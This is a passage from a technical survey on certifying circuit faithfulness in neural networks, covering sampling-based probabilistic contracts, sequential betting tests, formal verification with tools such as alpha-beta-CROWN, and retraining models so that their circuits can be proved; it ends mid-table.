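A few failures loosen the bound but leave it useful. The exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes as often wider than necessary. Its upper limit is the largest failure rate at which the probability of seeing no more failures than were observed is at least δ. One failure in 3,000 prompts raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, and three raise it to 0.26%.

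The distribution also has to consist mostly of inputs that meet the contract's precondition. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability of a contract as the probability that a random run satisfies "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". If only 1% of runs met the assumption, a component that failed on all of them would still satisfy the contract with probability 99%, because the other runs satisfy it automatically. Prompts from IOI templates avoid this problem because they are all instances of the task.

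### Letting the data set the tolerance

Researchers often don't know in advance what tolerance a circuit can meet. In that case, they can fix ε and use the sample to find τ. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derived a bound of this kind for circuits.

Let x_p be the true p-th percentile of the error, so that a random draw lies below it with probability p. The researcher draws n errors, sorts them and takes the k-th smallest as an upper limit for x_p. The limit is too low only if at least k of the n errors lie below x_p. The number of errors below x_p, Y, follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p, so

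Pr(the limit is valid) = Pr(Y ≤ k − 1)

To choose k, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add a safety margin m to the percentile p and round up, so that k = ⌈(p + m)n⌉. One row of their table has p = 0.95, m = 0.01 and n = 1,282, which gives k = ⌈1,230.7⌉ = 1,231. The 1,231st smallest divergence falls below the true 95th percentile only if at least 1,231 of the 1,282 divergences do. On average 1,218 do, and the binomial probability of 1,231 or more is just under 5%. The 1,231st smallest divergence is therefore an upper limit for the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. As a contract, this sets τ to that divergence and ε to 5%.

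Another row reaches the same confidence with 59 samples and a margin of 0.04. Since 0.99 × 59 = 58.4, k rounds up to 59, so the limit is the largest error in the sample. The limit falls below the 95th percentile only if all 59 errors do, which has probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. This is the zero-failure bound again, with the tolerance set at the largest error observed.

Nuclear engineers use the 59-sample version, which they call Wilks' formula, for computer simulations. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes its popularity to its simplicity and its fit with regulation. Its drawback is that the limit is loose. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested it on a case where the true 95th percentile was 1.645, and 59 runs gave an estimate of 2.313, which is 41% too high. Pal and Makai (2004),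 in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the procedure gives a higher limit with non-negligible probability. With 59 runs that probability is one half, because the largest of the 118 values from both batches is equally likely to be in either one. The bound is still correct, since it concerns 95% of outputs and not all of them, but the limit depends heavily on which samples are drawn. The larger sample of 1,282 gives a limit much closer to the true percentile.

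### Three circuits and a million pairs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso applied their method to the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small and to the docstring circuit in a four-layer attention-only transformer. For each task, they drew 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts to supply activations for resample ablation, then tested all one million pairs. They call the evaluation adversarial because it focuses on the pairs where the circuit and network differ most, but they found those pairs by random sampling.

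They also repeated the test with the pairing that earlier researchers used, in which the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one only in the decisive detail. For IOI, for example, both prompts have the same place and object. The table gives the KL divergence between the network's output and the circuit's.

| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any corrupted prompt | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
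| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any corrupted prompt | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any corrupted prompt | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

When the network is almost certain of one token, a divergence of k (in natural logarithms) means the circuit gives that token a probability of about e^(−k). IOI's mean of 5.15 then corresponds to a probability of 0.6%, and its 99th percentile to 0.01%.

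Of the ten worst IOI pairs with free pairing, four involve a kiss, two a necklace and four a basketball. The network ranked the right name first in all ten, but the circuit ranked "them" first in eight. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts and become active when a romantic object appears. The ablation probably contributes too, because in most of the corrupted prompts in this list, two people go somewhere and a third gives something. "Them" is a natural ending to such prompts, and the replacement activations may carry it into the circuit.

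The corrupted prompts also seem to explain the docstring failures. Seven of the ten worst pairs use the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file", and in all seven the circuit predicts "file" although the clean function has no such parameter. The worst greater-than pairs have a simpler explanation. Their clean prompts contain a late year such as 1694, which leaves only five possible endings, and their corrupted prompts contain a year ending in 01, which allows nearly all. The circuit's first choice still matched the network's in all ten of these greater-than pairs.

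Keeping the original pairing reduced the divergence everywhere, but the means fell more than the maxima. IOI's mean fell by a factor of nearly nine and its maximum by a factor of less than two, so the worst pair went from 5.6 to 15.5 standard deviations above the mean. In each of the ten worst IOI pairs under this pairing, the circuit ranked the giver's name above the correct one, as if it had answered "John" instead of "Mary", while the network ranked the correct name higher. Eight of the ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring.

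Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairing by arguing that Wang and colleagues' explanation does not mention the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. That makes the free pairing a fair test of the explanation, but the original pairing is a fairer test of the circuit because it keeps the ablation that earlier researchers used to find the circuit. The two pairings are different distributions, and each gives its own contract.

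### Why a million pairs can count as a thousand

With free pairing, the million pairs are not independent, because each clean prompt appears in 1,000 of them and a problem with one prompt can affect all 1,000. Matching each clean prompt with a different corrupted prompt would satisfy the independence condition, but it would leave only 1,000 pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting the million pairs as 1,000 independent draws, although they expect this to understate the sample's value.

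Under that count, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper limit for the true 99th percentile with 93% confidence. For IOI, the 99th percentile of 9.25 is only an estimate, and the upper limit lies between it and the 99.9th percentile of 10.81. The sample maximum of 14.64 also gives a bound, since with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of pairs diverge by more than that. A million independent pairs would have lowered the 0.3% to 0.0003%.

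For the original pairing, the million pairs were drawn independently, so these results support much tighter contracts. The greater-than circuit's 99.9th percentile is 0.46. With confidence indistinguishable from 100%, the circuit diverges from the network by more than 0.46 on at most 0.2% of pairs. This is a useful probabilistic contract, and it required only ordinary sampling. The same calculation for IOI gives a tolerance of 3.85, which means the circuit may assign a probability of 2% to a name that the network is sure of. That contract is equally valid but nearly useless, though it does show how poor the circuit is.

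### Choosing the circuit and checking it on the same data

The bounds above assume that the circuit was fixed before the researcher drew the test prompts. Suppose instead that a search tests 100 circuits on the same 300 prompts, and that each circuit has a true failure rate of 1%. Each circuit passes all 300 prompts with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the circuits fail independently, the probability that at least one passes is over 99%. A researcher who keeps a circuit that passed and applies the zero-failure bound will wrongly certify a failure rate below 1%.

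He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured how often this happens in GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture. They tested whether some small set of attention heads carries the answer to an IOI prompt. For each set, they ran the network on one prompt but replaced the heads' outputs at the last word with those from a donor prompt with a different repeated name. The intervention succeeds if the network then prefers the donor's answer. They computed the success rates of all candidate sets on 2,048 prompt pairs, so they knew which claims were true. They then imitated the usual practice of testing every candidate on one batch and accepting the claim that some set's success rate exceeds a threshold if any set scored above it. With thresholds half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, this procedure accepted the false claim 38% of the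 time on 100 prompts and 16% on 2,000.

The simplest remedy is to draw fresh prompts after the search has finished. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) notes the usual drawback, that data withheld for testing can't improve the design. This hardly matters for IOI, where templates generate as many prompts as anyone needs, but it does matter for tasks with a small fixed dataset.

Alternatively, the researcher can divide δ by the number of candidates. For the 100 circuits above, this raises the bound from 1% to ln(100/0.05)/300, or 2.5%. Even if the candidates include all 2^144 possible sets of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, 3,000 clean prompts give a bound of 3.4%, regardless of how the search chose among them. The correction is useless for circuits made of edges, because the network has more than 9,000 edges between heads alone, and with more than 2^9,000 possible circuits the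 bound exceeds 100%.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A researcher who watches the results come in has a similar problem. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a batch of 3,000 prompts contains no failures about 5% of the time, so someone who draws a new batch whenever one contains a failure has a 64% chance of getting a failure-free batch within twenty attempts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that stay valid under such repeated checking.

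The tighter of his methods treats the test as a betting game. To test the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1%, a gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on each prompt passing, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. Each pass multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and a failure loses everything. If the hypothesis is true, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore stop as soon as it does and reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence. This takes 299 clean prompts, which matches the zero-failure bound. A gambler who stakes half the money each time needs 595 clean prompts but can continue after a failure, and each failure adds about 138 to the number needed.

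Asiaee applied his method to IOI in GPT-2 small. He ran the network on corrupted prompts, restored the activations of selected heads from the clean prompts, and measured how much of the logit difference returned, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a circuit of 13 heads, 357 samples were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 0.95. Hoeffding's bound, which is older and simpler, could not certify this within 2,000 samples. Three heads alone reached the same threshold after 840 samples.

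These certificates limit only an average, so they are weaker than the contract at the start of this section. An average recovery of 0.95 implies that at most 10% of prompts recover less than half of the logit difference, but it would also allow every prompt to fall short by 0.05. The score treats any recovery above 1 as exactly 1, so overshoots can't cancel shortfalls, and the circuit that alternates between logit differences of 4.5 and 1.5 would score 0.75 instead of 1. But this cap also hides overshoots, so a circuit that always doubled the network's logit difference would score 1.

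Asiaee's method also lets researchers sample more often from inputs likely to cause failures, then reweight the results so that they still describe the original distribution. But in his comparison on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, plain random sampling needed fewer samples at the median, both to certify a good simplification of the network and to expose a bad one.

He and colleagues combine the betting idea with a search. They divide the initial money among the candidates in the order the search proposes them, and bet each candidate's share only on evidence gathered after its proposal. The search can therefore use earlier results in any way to choose new candidates. In 3,600 trials on GPT-2 models, the method never accepted a claim that was false by half a percentage point.

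The team then audited seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on IOI, capital-city recall and multiple-choice questions. They wrote down each claim and the number of queries they expected it to need before the first test, and drew a new pair of prompts for every query. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using 32 to about 45,000 queries for each. The success-rate thresholds in the claims ranged from 50% to 98%, and every certified set also passed on a separate validation sample.

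The high success rate is partly due to the choice of claims. A pilot study had already put each claim's best candidate above its threshold, and the team ran only the audits they expected to fit their budget. Claims whose true rate is close to the threshold need the most queries, since halving the gap quadruples the number required. The certified statement is that replacing certain heads' outputs changes the answer while the rest of the network runs normally, which is not quite agreement between circuit and network. But the method needs only a series of passes and failures, so it would work just as well if a failure were defined as d(x) exceeding τ.

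### What the contract depends on

Sampling can therefore turn a faithfulness test into a probabilistic contract, provided that the researcher draws the test inputs independently from a named distribution. Templates define such a distribution, but nobody has a comparable rule for generating "every sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other". *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that a failure probability depends on both the model and the prompt distribution, so a new distribution changes the quantity being estimated. The change can be large. One of Asiaee's simplified digit classifiers agreed with the original network 98% of the time when he swapped each internal unit's value with probability 0.1, and 56% of the time when he raised the probability to 0.5.

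For circuits, the wording of the prompts matters as much. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects and found that the prompt templates fall into two groups whose circuits share almost no edges. They argue that because people can phrase a task in countless ways, a circuit that covers them all may be impossible to find. A contract for one set of templates is no evidence about the others, and it gives even less assurance when someone else chooses the prompts.

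The researcher must also fix the tolerance, or at least the rule that sets it, in advance. Taking the 1,231st of 1,282 values is legitimate because the rule does not depend on the results. A researcher who compares several percentiles and error measures and then reports the most flattering combination must divide δ among all the combinations compared. The same applies to a researcher who issues many contracts, because each has its own chance of being false, which matters when the contracts have to work together.

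Even a contract that meets these conditions can hold while the circuit misses most of the network's mistakes, as the 26-head IOI circuit does. A researcher who cares about mistakes can write a separate contract that covers only prompts the network gets wrong. Because such prompts are rare, collecting 300 of them, enough for a 1% bound, would take about 35,000 draws at the error rate Zhang and colleagues observed.

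A sample of size n also can't resolve probabilities far below 1/n. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with harmful responses. At one setting of the model's randomness, the sample contained no harmful response, so the Clopper-Pearson lower limit was zero. At another it contained four, and the limits jumped as these appeared. A test of 3,000 prompts with no failures cannot distinguish a circuit that never fails from one that fails once in 100,000 prompts. If the network handles a million prompts a day, a failure rate of 0.1% still allows a thousand failures daily. Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion draws with no failures, unless the researcher accepts an estimate that extrapolates beyond the sample.

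## The case for proof over whole regions of input

A random test with no failures puts an upper bound on how often the circuit and network disagree, but that bound stays above zero however many prompts the researcher draws. A verifier can lower the bound to zero for a chosen region by calculating how far the outputs can range over the whole region at once. The result therefore covers infinitely many inputs, including any that an adversary might pick there.

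### Bounding a network with two units

Consider a network with a single input x and two ReLU units. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network adds the two results:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose a researcher thinks that ReLU(x) is the whole circuit, sets the other unit to zero, and tests x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The circuit and the network agree exactly at all three points, but at x = 1.2 the circuit outputs 1.2 and the network outputs 1.4. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit fails for every x above 1.1. Those inputs make up a twelfth of the interval from 0 to 1.2, so three random draws from it would miss the failure 77% of the time.

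A verifier can find the failure by passing the whole interval through the network. If x lies between 0 and 1.2, then x − 1 lies between −1 and 0.2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2. The ablated unit is the only difference between circuit and network, so they differ by at most 0.2. This bound exceeds the tolerance, so it doesn't prove the contract, and running the circuit and network at x = 1.2 gives a counterexample. On the interval from 0 to 1.1, the same calculation bounds the difference at 0.1, which proves the contract for every point in that interval.

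The calculation was easy because we cancelled the shared unit, ReLU(x), by hand. A verifier that bounds the two outputs separately finds that the network's output lies between 0 and 1.4 and the circuit's between 0 and 1.2, so it can only conclude that their difference lies between −1.2 and 1.4. These bounds are correct but useless, because they allow impossible combinations, such as the network running on x = 0 while the circuit runs on x = 1.2.

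Linear bounds avoid much of this loss by expressing each unit's bounds in terms of x. On the interval from 0 to 1.2, ReLU(x) is simply x. ReLU(x − 1) bends at x = 1, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. The lower line is 0, and the upper line is x/6, which joins the unit's values at the ends of the interval, 0 and 0.2. The network's output therefore lies between x and x + x/6. Subtracting the circuit's output, x, leaves a difference between 0 and x/6, which is at most 0.2. At x = 1, however, the upper line still allows a difference of 0.17 although the true difference is 0, and in a larger network such slack accumulates from layer to layer.

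When the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the problem. It can split the input region into smaller pieces, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would create 2^3,072 pieces. Verifiers for large inputs therefore usually split on a unit's two cases. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is 0 for x up to 1 and x − 1 above that, and in each case the network is a straight line that the verifier can bound exactly. Researchers call this combination of bounding and splitting branch and bound.

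### Verifiers in practice

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest for neural network verifiers. In each task, a verifier must prove or refute a worst-case contract, made up of a precondition on a network's input and a condition on its output, within a time limit. The best tools use graphics processors to compute linear bounds, which they combine with branch and bound. Several also begin with a quick search for a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 contracts and refuting 1,182.

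A verifier's proof is only as reliable as the verifier. The competition organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they rely on disagreements between tools and a few benchmarks with known answers to find errors. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run in finite precision, so rounding can make the verdict on an input very close to the boundary depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

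### What an exact answer costs

A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative within the region gives the verifier two cases to check. With 50 such units there are 2^50 combinations, or about a million billion. Good bounds settle most of them together, but in the worst case the verifier may have to check a large share of them.

There are theoretical reasons to expect some hard cases. For a ReLU network and linear conditions, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, because once we know which units are on, only a system of linear inequalities remains. But a fast way of finding a solution would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

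One of the competition's benchmarks, which turns 3-SAT formulas into networks, shows why verification is hard. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition can be met in three ways, and the problem is to meet them all at once. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for every variable. Some of its units compute whether the formula holds, and others detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A counterexample to the contract exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

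Until recently, many researchers would have said that exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case. That conclusion rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) for n variables. The practical gain is small. For a million variables, √log n is about 4, so the exponent shrinks to about a quarter, ignoring constants. The algorithm also doesn't automatically give a faster verifier, because translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can make the problem much larger. It is still unknown whether any NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time.

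### Two contracts for a circuit

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan use α,β-CROWN to search for circuits that come with a proof. They start from a few sample inputs x_1, …, x_k and draw a ball around each, containing every input in which no pixel differs from the sample by more than a given radius. The region Z consists of all these balls together. Let f_G(z) be the network's output on z, and f_C(z; a) the circuit's output when the components outside it hold the values a. A circuit is *input-robust* if

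for every z in Z: |f_C(z; a) − f_G(z)| ≤ τ

Here the ablation is fixed (the experiments use zeros) and the input varies. A circuit is *patching-robust* if

for every sample x_j and every a in A(Z): |f_C(x_j; a) − f_G(x_j)| ≤ τ

A(Z) contains every combination of values that the outside components take when the full network runs on an input in Z. This contract fixes the input at one of the samples and varies the ablation.

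Both formulas compare two networks, but verifiers have usually accepted only one. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the two into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. For a ten-class task, the combined network has twenty outputs, and the contract requires the full network's and the circuit's outputs for the correct class to differ by at most τ. In the two-unit example, the combined network would output both ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x).

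For patching robustness, the circuit runs on the sample x_j while the full network runs on a varying input from the ball. Extra connections carry the values of components outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit. A third branch makes it possible to prove both contracts at once. This workaround may soon be unnecessary, since the specification language the competition introduced in 2026 can express properties of several networks.

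The search is greedy. It starts with the full network, which trivially agrees with itself, and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. For each component, the verifier checks whether the contract would still hold without it, and the search removes the component only if the verifier returns a proof. Each check gets at most 45 seconds of splitting, and the component stays if time runs out. The remaining circuit is therefore proven to satisfy the contract.

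### When a larger circuit is less faithful

Adding components to a circuit can make it match the network less closely. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three units, P = ReLU(x), Q = ReLU(x) and R = x, whose output is P − Q + R. For x between 0 and 1, P and Q cancel and the network outputs x, so under zero ablation the circuit containing only R matches it exactly. Adding P makes the output 2x, an error of up to 1, and adding Q as well removes the error.

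The greedy search therefore starts from all three units and stops there, because removing any one of them changes the output. The resulting circuit satisfies the contract but contains two unnecessary units, since R alone is enough.

The team proves that adding a component to the circuit can't break the contract under certain conditions. The contract must cover input robustness and patching robustness together, and the region that supplies the replacement values must include the region of inputs. The set of possible replacement values must also allow values from one input to be combined freely with values from another. A component added to the circuit then computes its own value instead of receiving a replacement, and the proof for the smaller circuit already covered that value. Under these conditions, the greedy search ends with a circuit that contains no smaller circuit satisfying the contract.

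The mixing condition is demanding, and the three-unit network violates it. If P and Q both receive values from the same replacement input, they cancel, and R alone still passes. Once P joins the circuit, it computes its value from the actual input while Q keeps a value from the replacement input, so the two no longer cancel and the error can again reach 1. Networks with several layers also violate the condition, because each layer's values follow from those in the layer before it, and no single input will normally produce one image's early values together with another image's late ones. The guarantee that the circuit has no superfluous parts depends on the condition, but the proved tolerance does not.

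The same caution applies to the method for finding the smallest possible circuit. It looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose joint removal from the network breaks the contract. If adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid, every valid circuit contains at least one member of each blocking set. The size of the smallest set that includes a member of each blocking set is then a lower limit on the size of any valid circuit. On a small digit classifier, some of the greedy circuits matched this limit. Listing all blocking sets of up to three components took thousands of queries for a single image.

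### Proved and sampled circuits compared

Hadad and colleagues tested four small vision networks. Three are classifiers, one each for photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from an image of the runway. The components are single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others.

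For each batch of three images, they ran the greedy search twice. One version required a proof from the verifier that the circuit stayed within the tolerance over the three balls. The other, which they call sampling-based, only checked the tolerance on the three images. They then used the verifier to test whether the circuits from the sampling-based search also stayed within the tolerance over the balls. The table gives averages over 100 batches, or 129 for GTSRB.

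| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that kept the tolerance over the region | Size of proved circuits | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(For MNIST, one of the paper's tables lists 31 components, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

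All of the proved circuits stayed within the tolerance, as their proofs guarantee. They were 2% to 26% larger than the sampled circuits, which took less than a second to find. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of batches on which the verifier ran out of time while checking the sampled circuit.

On GTSRB, no pixel value could change by more than 0.001 within the balls, yet a circuit that matched the network on three images still broke a generous tolerance of 5.0 somewhere in the balls in 72% of cases. Agreement at a few points is therefore poor evidence of agreement nearby, as in the two-unit example. The baseline never tested altered images, so the comparison doesn't show that testing in general fails. Random points from the balls, or a search that follows the network's gradient towards larger errors, would probably have exposed many of these failures with little computation. The verifier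 is distinctively useful for the remaining circuits, where such a search finds nothing and only a proof can exclude a failure.

The contract in this experiment restricts only the correct class's logit, so a circuit could meet it and still give another class a higher logit. On MNIST, the team also tried a contract that requires the circuit to preserve at least half of the network's margin between its top two classes. Sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and satisfied this contract 73% of the time, while proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons. When the contract limited the error on every logit to 4.0, 6% of the sampled circuits passed, and the proved circuits kept an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

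Larger balls also lead to larger circuits. Proved MNIST circuits averaged 14.5 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 28.8 at 0.05. TaxiNet's reached 7.9 of 8 filters at a radius of 0.01. Some of these additions may be necessary, since the circuit has to match the network on more varied inputs. Others probably reflect the verifier's limits. At the largest MNIST radius, the search took about 50 seconds per neuron, more than the 45 seconds allowed for splitting, so many queries must have come close to the limit or run out of time. A proved circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains little, even though it is safe to rely on.

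### Proofs about the ablation

In the patching experiments, one search used zero ablation, another used mean ablation, and a third required a proof covering every replacement value that the balls can produce. The verifier then checked the zero-ablation and mean-ablation circuits against the same range of values. For these two searches, each table cell gives the average circuit size and the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance.

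| Network | Found with zero ablation | Found with mean ablation | Size of proved circuits | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1; 46.4% | 64.1; 33.3% | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 20.0; 58.0% | 19.2; 55.7% | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 32.6; 38.0% | 33.4; 40.5% | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8; 57.1% | 5.4; 63.3% | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

These results are less secure than those for input robustness. The percentages leave out 12% of the MNIST batches and 31% of the CIFAR-10 batches, because verification was inconclusive for the circuits found on them with zero or mean ablation. The CIFAR-10 circuits also keep about 90% of the filters, whichever method found them, so they exclude little of the network.

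The proof also establishes less than its name suggests. In resample ablation of an IOI circuit, the replacement values come from a sentence that lacks the decisive detail. Here they come from an image almost identical to the original, so the ablated components keep nearly all their information about it. At a radius of zero they would keep all of it, and an empty circuit would match the network perfectly. The MNIST results follow this pattern, with proved circuits averaging 23.2 neurons at a radius of 0.05 and 11.3 at 0.005. In a related experiment, the search for the smallest circuit once returned a circuit with no components. A patching-robust circuit therefore shows which components can vary slightly without consequence, but not which ones carry out the behaviour.

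### Sampled centres

A proof over a ball covers every point in the ball but none outside it. A new photograph of a bird will almost certainly lie outside all the balls around earlier ones. Conclusions about new images therefore still depend on statistical inference from the chosen centres, which Hadad and colleagues took from test images that the network handles correctly. They also searched for a separate circuit for each batch, so the 100 proofs for CIFAR-10 cover 100 circuits, each verified only around the three images in its batch.

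To support a claim about a whole class of images, a researcher could combine proof with sampling. They would fix one circuit, draw 300 fresh images, and use the verifier to check whether the circuit stays within tolerance throughout the ball around each. If the verifier returns 300 proofs, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of such images have a ball containing a failure. This contract is stronger than one for the images alone because it also covers small changes to them, but it is still probabilistic and tied to the distribution of images. A query that runs out of time has to count as a failure.

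### Transformers and text

Verifiers still handle transformers poorly. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers vision transformers, and its proposers kept the networks small because transformers are hard to verify. The networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small. Another benchmark in the competition uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size is not the only obstacle. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and linear bounds on such products are loose. Verifying a network piece by piece can make each problem smaller, but the guarantees for the pieces must combine into one for the whole network.

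Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, make more progress on transformers by proving something more modest. They check whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when the vectors that encode the words change slightly, rather than comparing a circuit with its network. They use polynomial bounds instead of linear ones, which lets them represent the products in attention exactly.

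The method was tested on two duplicate token heads from the IOI circuit, both in GPT-2 small's first layer, using 60 prompts. At a radius of 0.0005, one head provably kept its target on every prompt, and the other on only 1.7% of them. This difference probably comes from the heads rather than the method, because the bounds are close to exact in the first layer. At a radius of 0.001, they certified 70% of cases there, while a strong search for counterexamples found none in 73%.

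The bounds loosen with depth. At the same radius, the method certified 48% of cases in the second layer, while the search found no counterexample in 78%. In the third layer, the figures were 27% and 63%. The certificates beyond the first layer are also not complete proofs, because they depend on an estimate of the approximation error that the team obtained by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor. The researchers found no counterexample to any certificate in 450 checks, which is good but only statistical evidence.

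For text, the more basic problem is choosing the region. Slightly altering every pixel of a photograph gives another photograph, but no sentence is slightly different from "Mary and John went to the store" in the same sense. Zhang, Huang and colleagues draw a ball around the vectors that encode a sentence's words, but by their measurements the balls reach only 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest sentence with one token changed. Each ball therefore contains only one real sentence, its centre, so for anyone who can only type text, the proof adds nothing to running the model on that sentence once.

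Researchers have tried to build regions that contain more real text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues enclosed five paraphrases of the same length in one region, up to 3,500 times as wide as the ball, and still certified some of the heads in a very small language model. The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition takes a sentence with its misspelt and reworded versions, uses a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and draws the smallest box that holds them all. The verifier must then show that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. This proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. Most points in both kinds of region correspond to no sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the region.

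A worst-case contract over a finite list of prompts can be established without a verifier. The IOI templates and word lists generate a limited number of sentences, so with a fixed ablation value a researcher can do this by running the circuit and the network on each one. Resample ablation requires checking every allowed pairing of a prompt with a replacement prompt, so a list of 10,000 prompts can need up to 100 million circuit runs.

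## The case for changing the network so that its circuit can be proved

A circuit from an ordinary trained network will probably have exceptions when every prompt on a list is checked. Training rewards a network for predicting text and does nothing to make a behaviour depend on a few components that never fail. The 26-head IOI circuit misses most of its network's errors, and Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one version of a task often fails on another. Some researchers therefore prefer to change the network until it contains a circuit simple enough for proofs.

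Neel Somani, an independent researcher, argues in his essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* that because a language model is engineered software, researchers can permanently modify it as well as study it. He wants claims that hold for every input in a limited domain and do not rest on sampling. He compares this to web browsers: nobody can prove that a browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely.

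### Retraining for smaller circuits

Retraining can certainly make circuits smaller. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, got circuits about 16 times smaller by training models whose weights are mostly zero, although such models are very inefficient to train and run. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model and repeats four steps:

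1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated importance to one behaviour.
2. Remove the weakest 30%, using resample ablation.
3. Train a small addition to the weights until the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by at most five percentage points and the model still predicts other text nearly as well. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller one.

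Across four behaviours and eight models with up to four billion parameters, circuits in the retrained models had on average 8.1 times fewer edges than those the best method found in the unchanged models, at comparable accuracy. They were smaller in 30 of the 32 combinations of behaviour and model. The same search without retraining gave circuits 7.4 times larger, so the gain comes from changing the weights rather than from a better search.

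Small circuits make exhaustive checks possible. Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of their 26 heads, but Senthil Kumar tested every subset in 19 circuits of at most 13 edges. In 11 of them, no smaller subset kept the required accuracy. The worst of the others had 12 edges when 3 would have been enough.

These circuits are still not exact. The procedure allows some loss of accuracy, and Senthil Kumar tested the circuits on sampled prompts but proved nothing about them. They also describe the retrained model rather than the original. The median circuit chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of the test prompts, and retraining raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 9% on unseen text.

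### Four properties of a circuit

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) aims for exact statements that a program can prove. He uses an SMT solver, which takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To prove a property, he has the solver search for a violation, and the property holds if the solver proves that there is none.

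His two tasks come from the syntax of code. In quote closing, the model must end a string with a single or a double quotation mark, whichever opened it. In bracket type, it must choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. A short reference program gives the right answer, ref(x), for each prompt x. Let S be a finite list of prompts, and let choice(C, x) be whichever of the two candidate tokens the circuit C gives the higher logit. Somani defines four properties.

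| Property | Exact statement |
|---|---|
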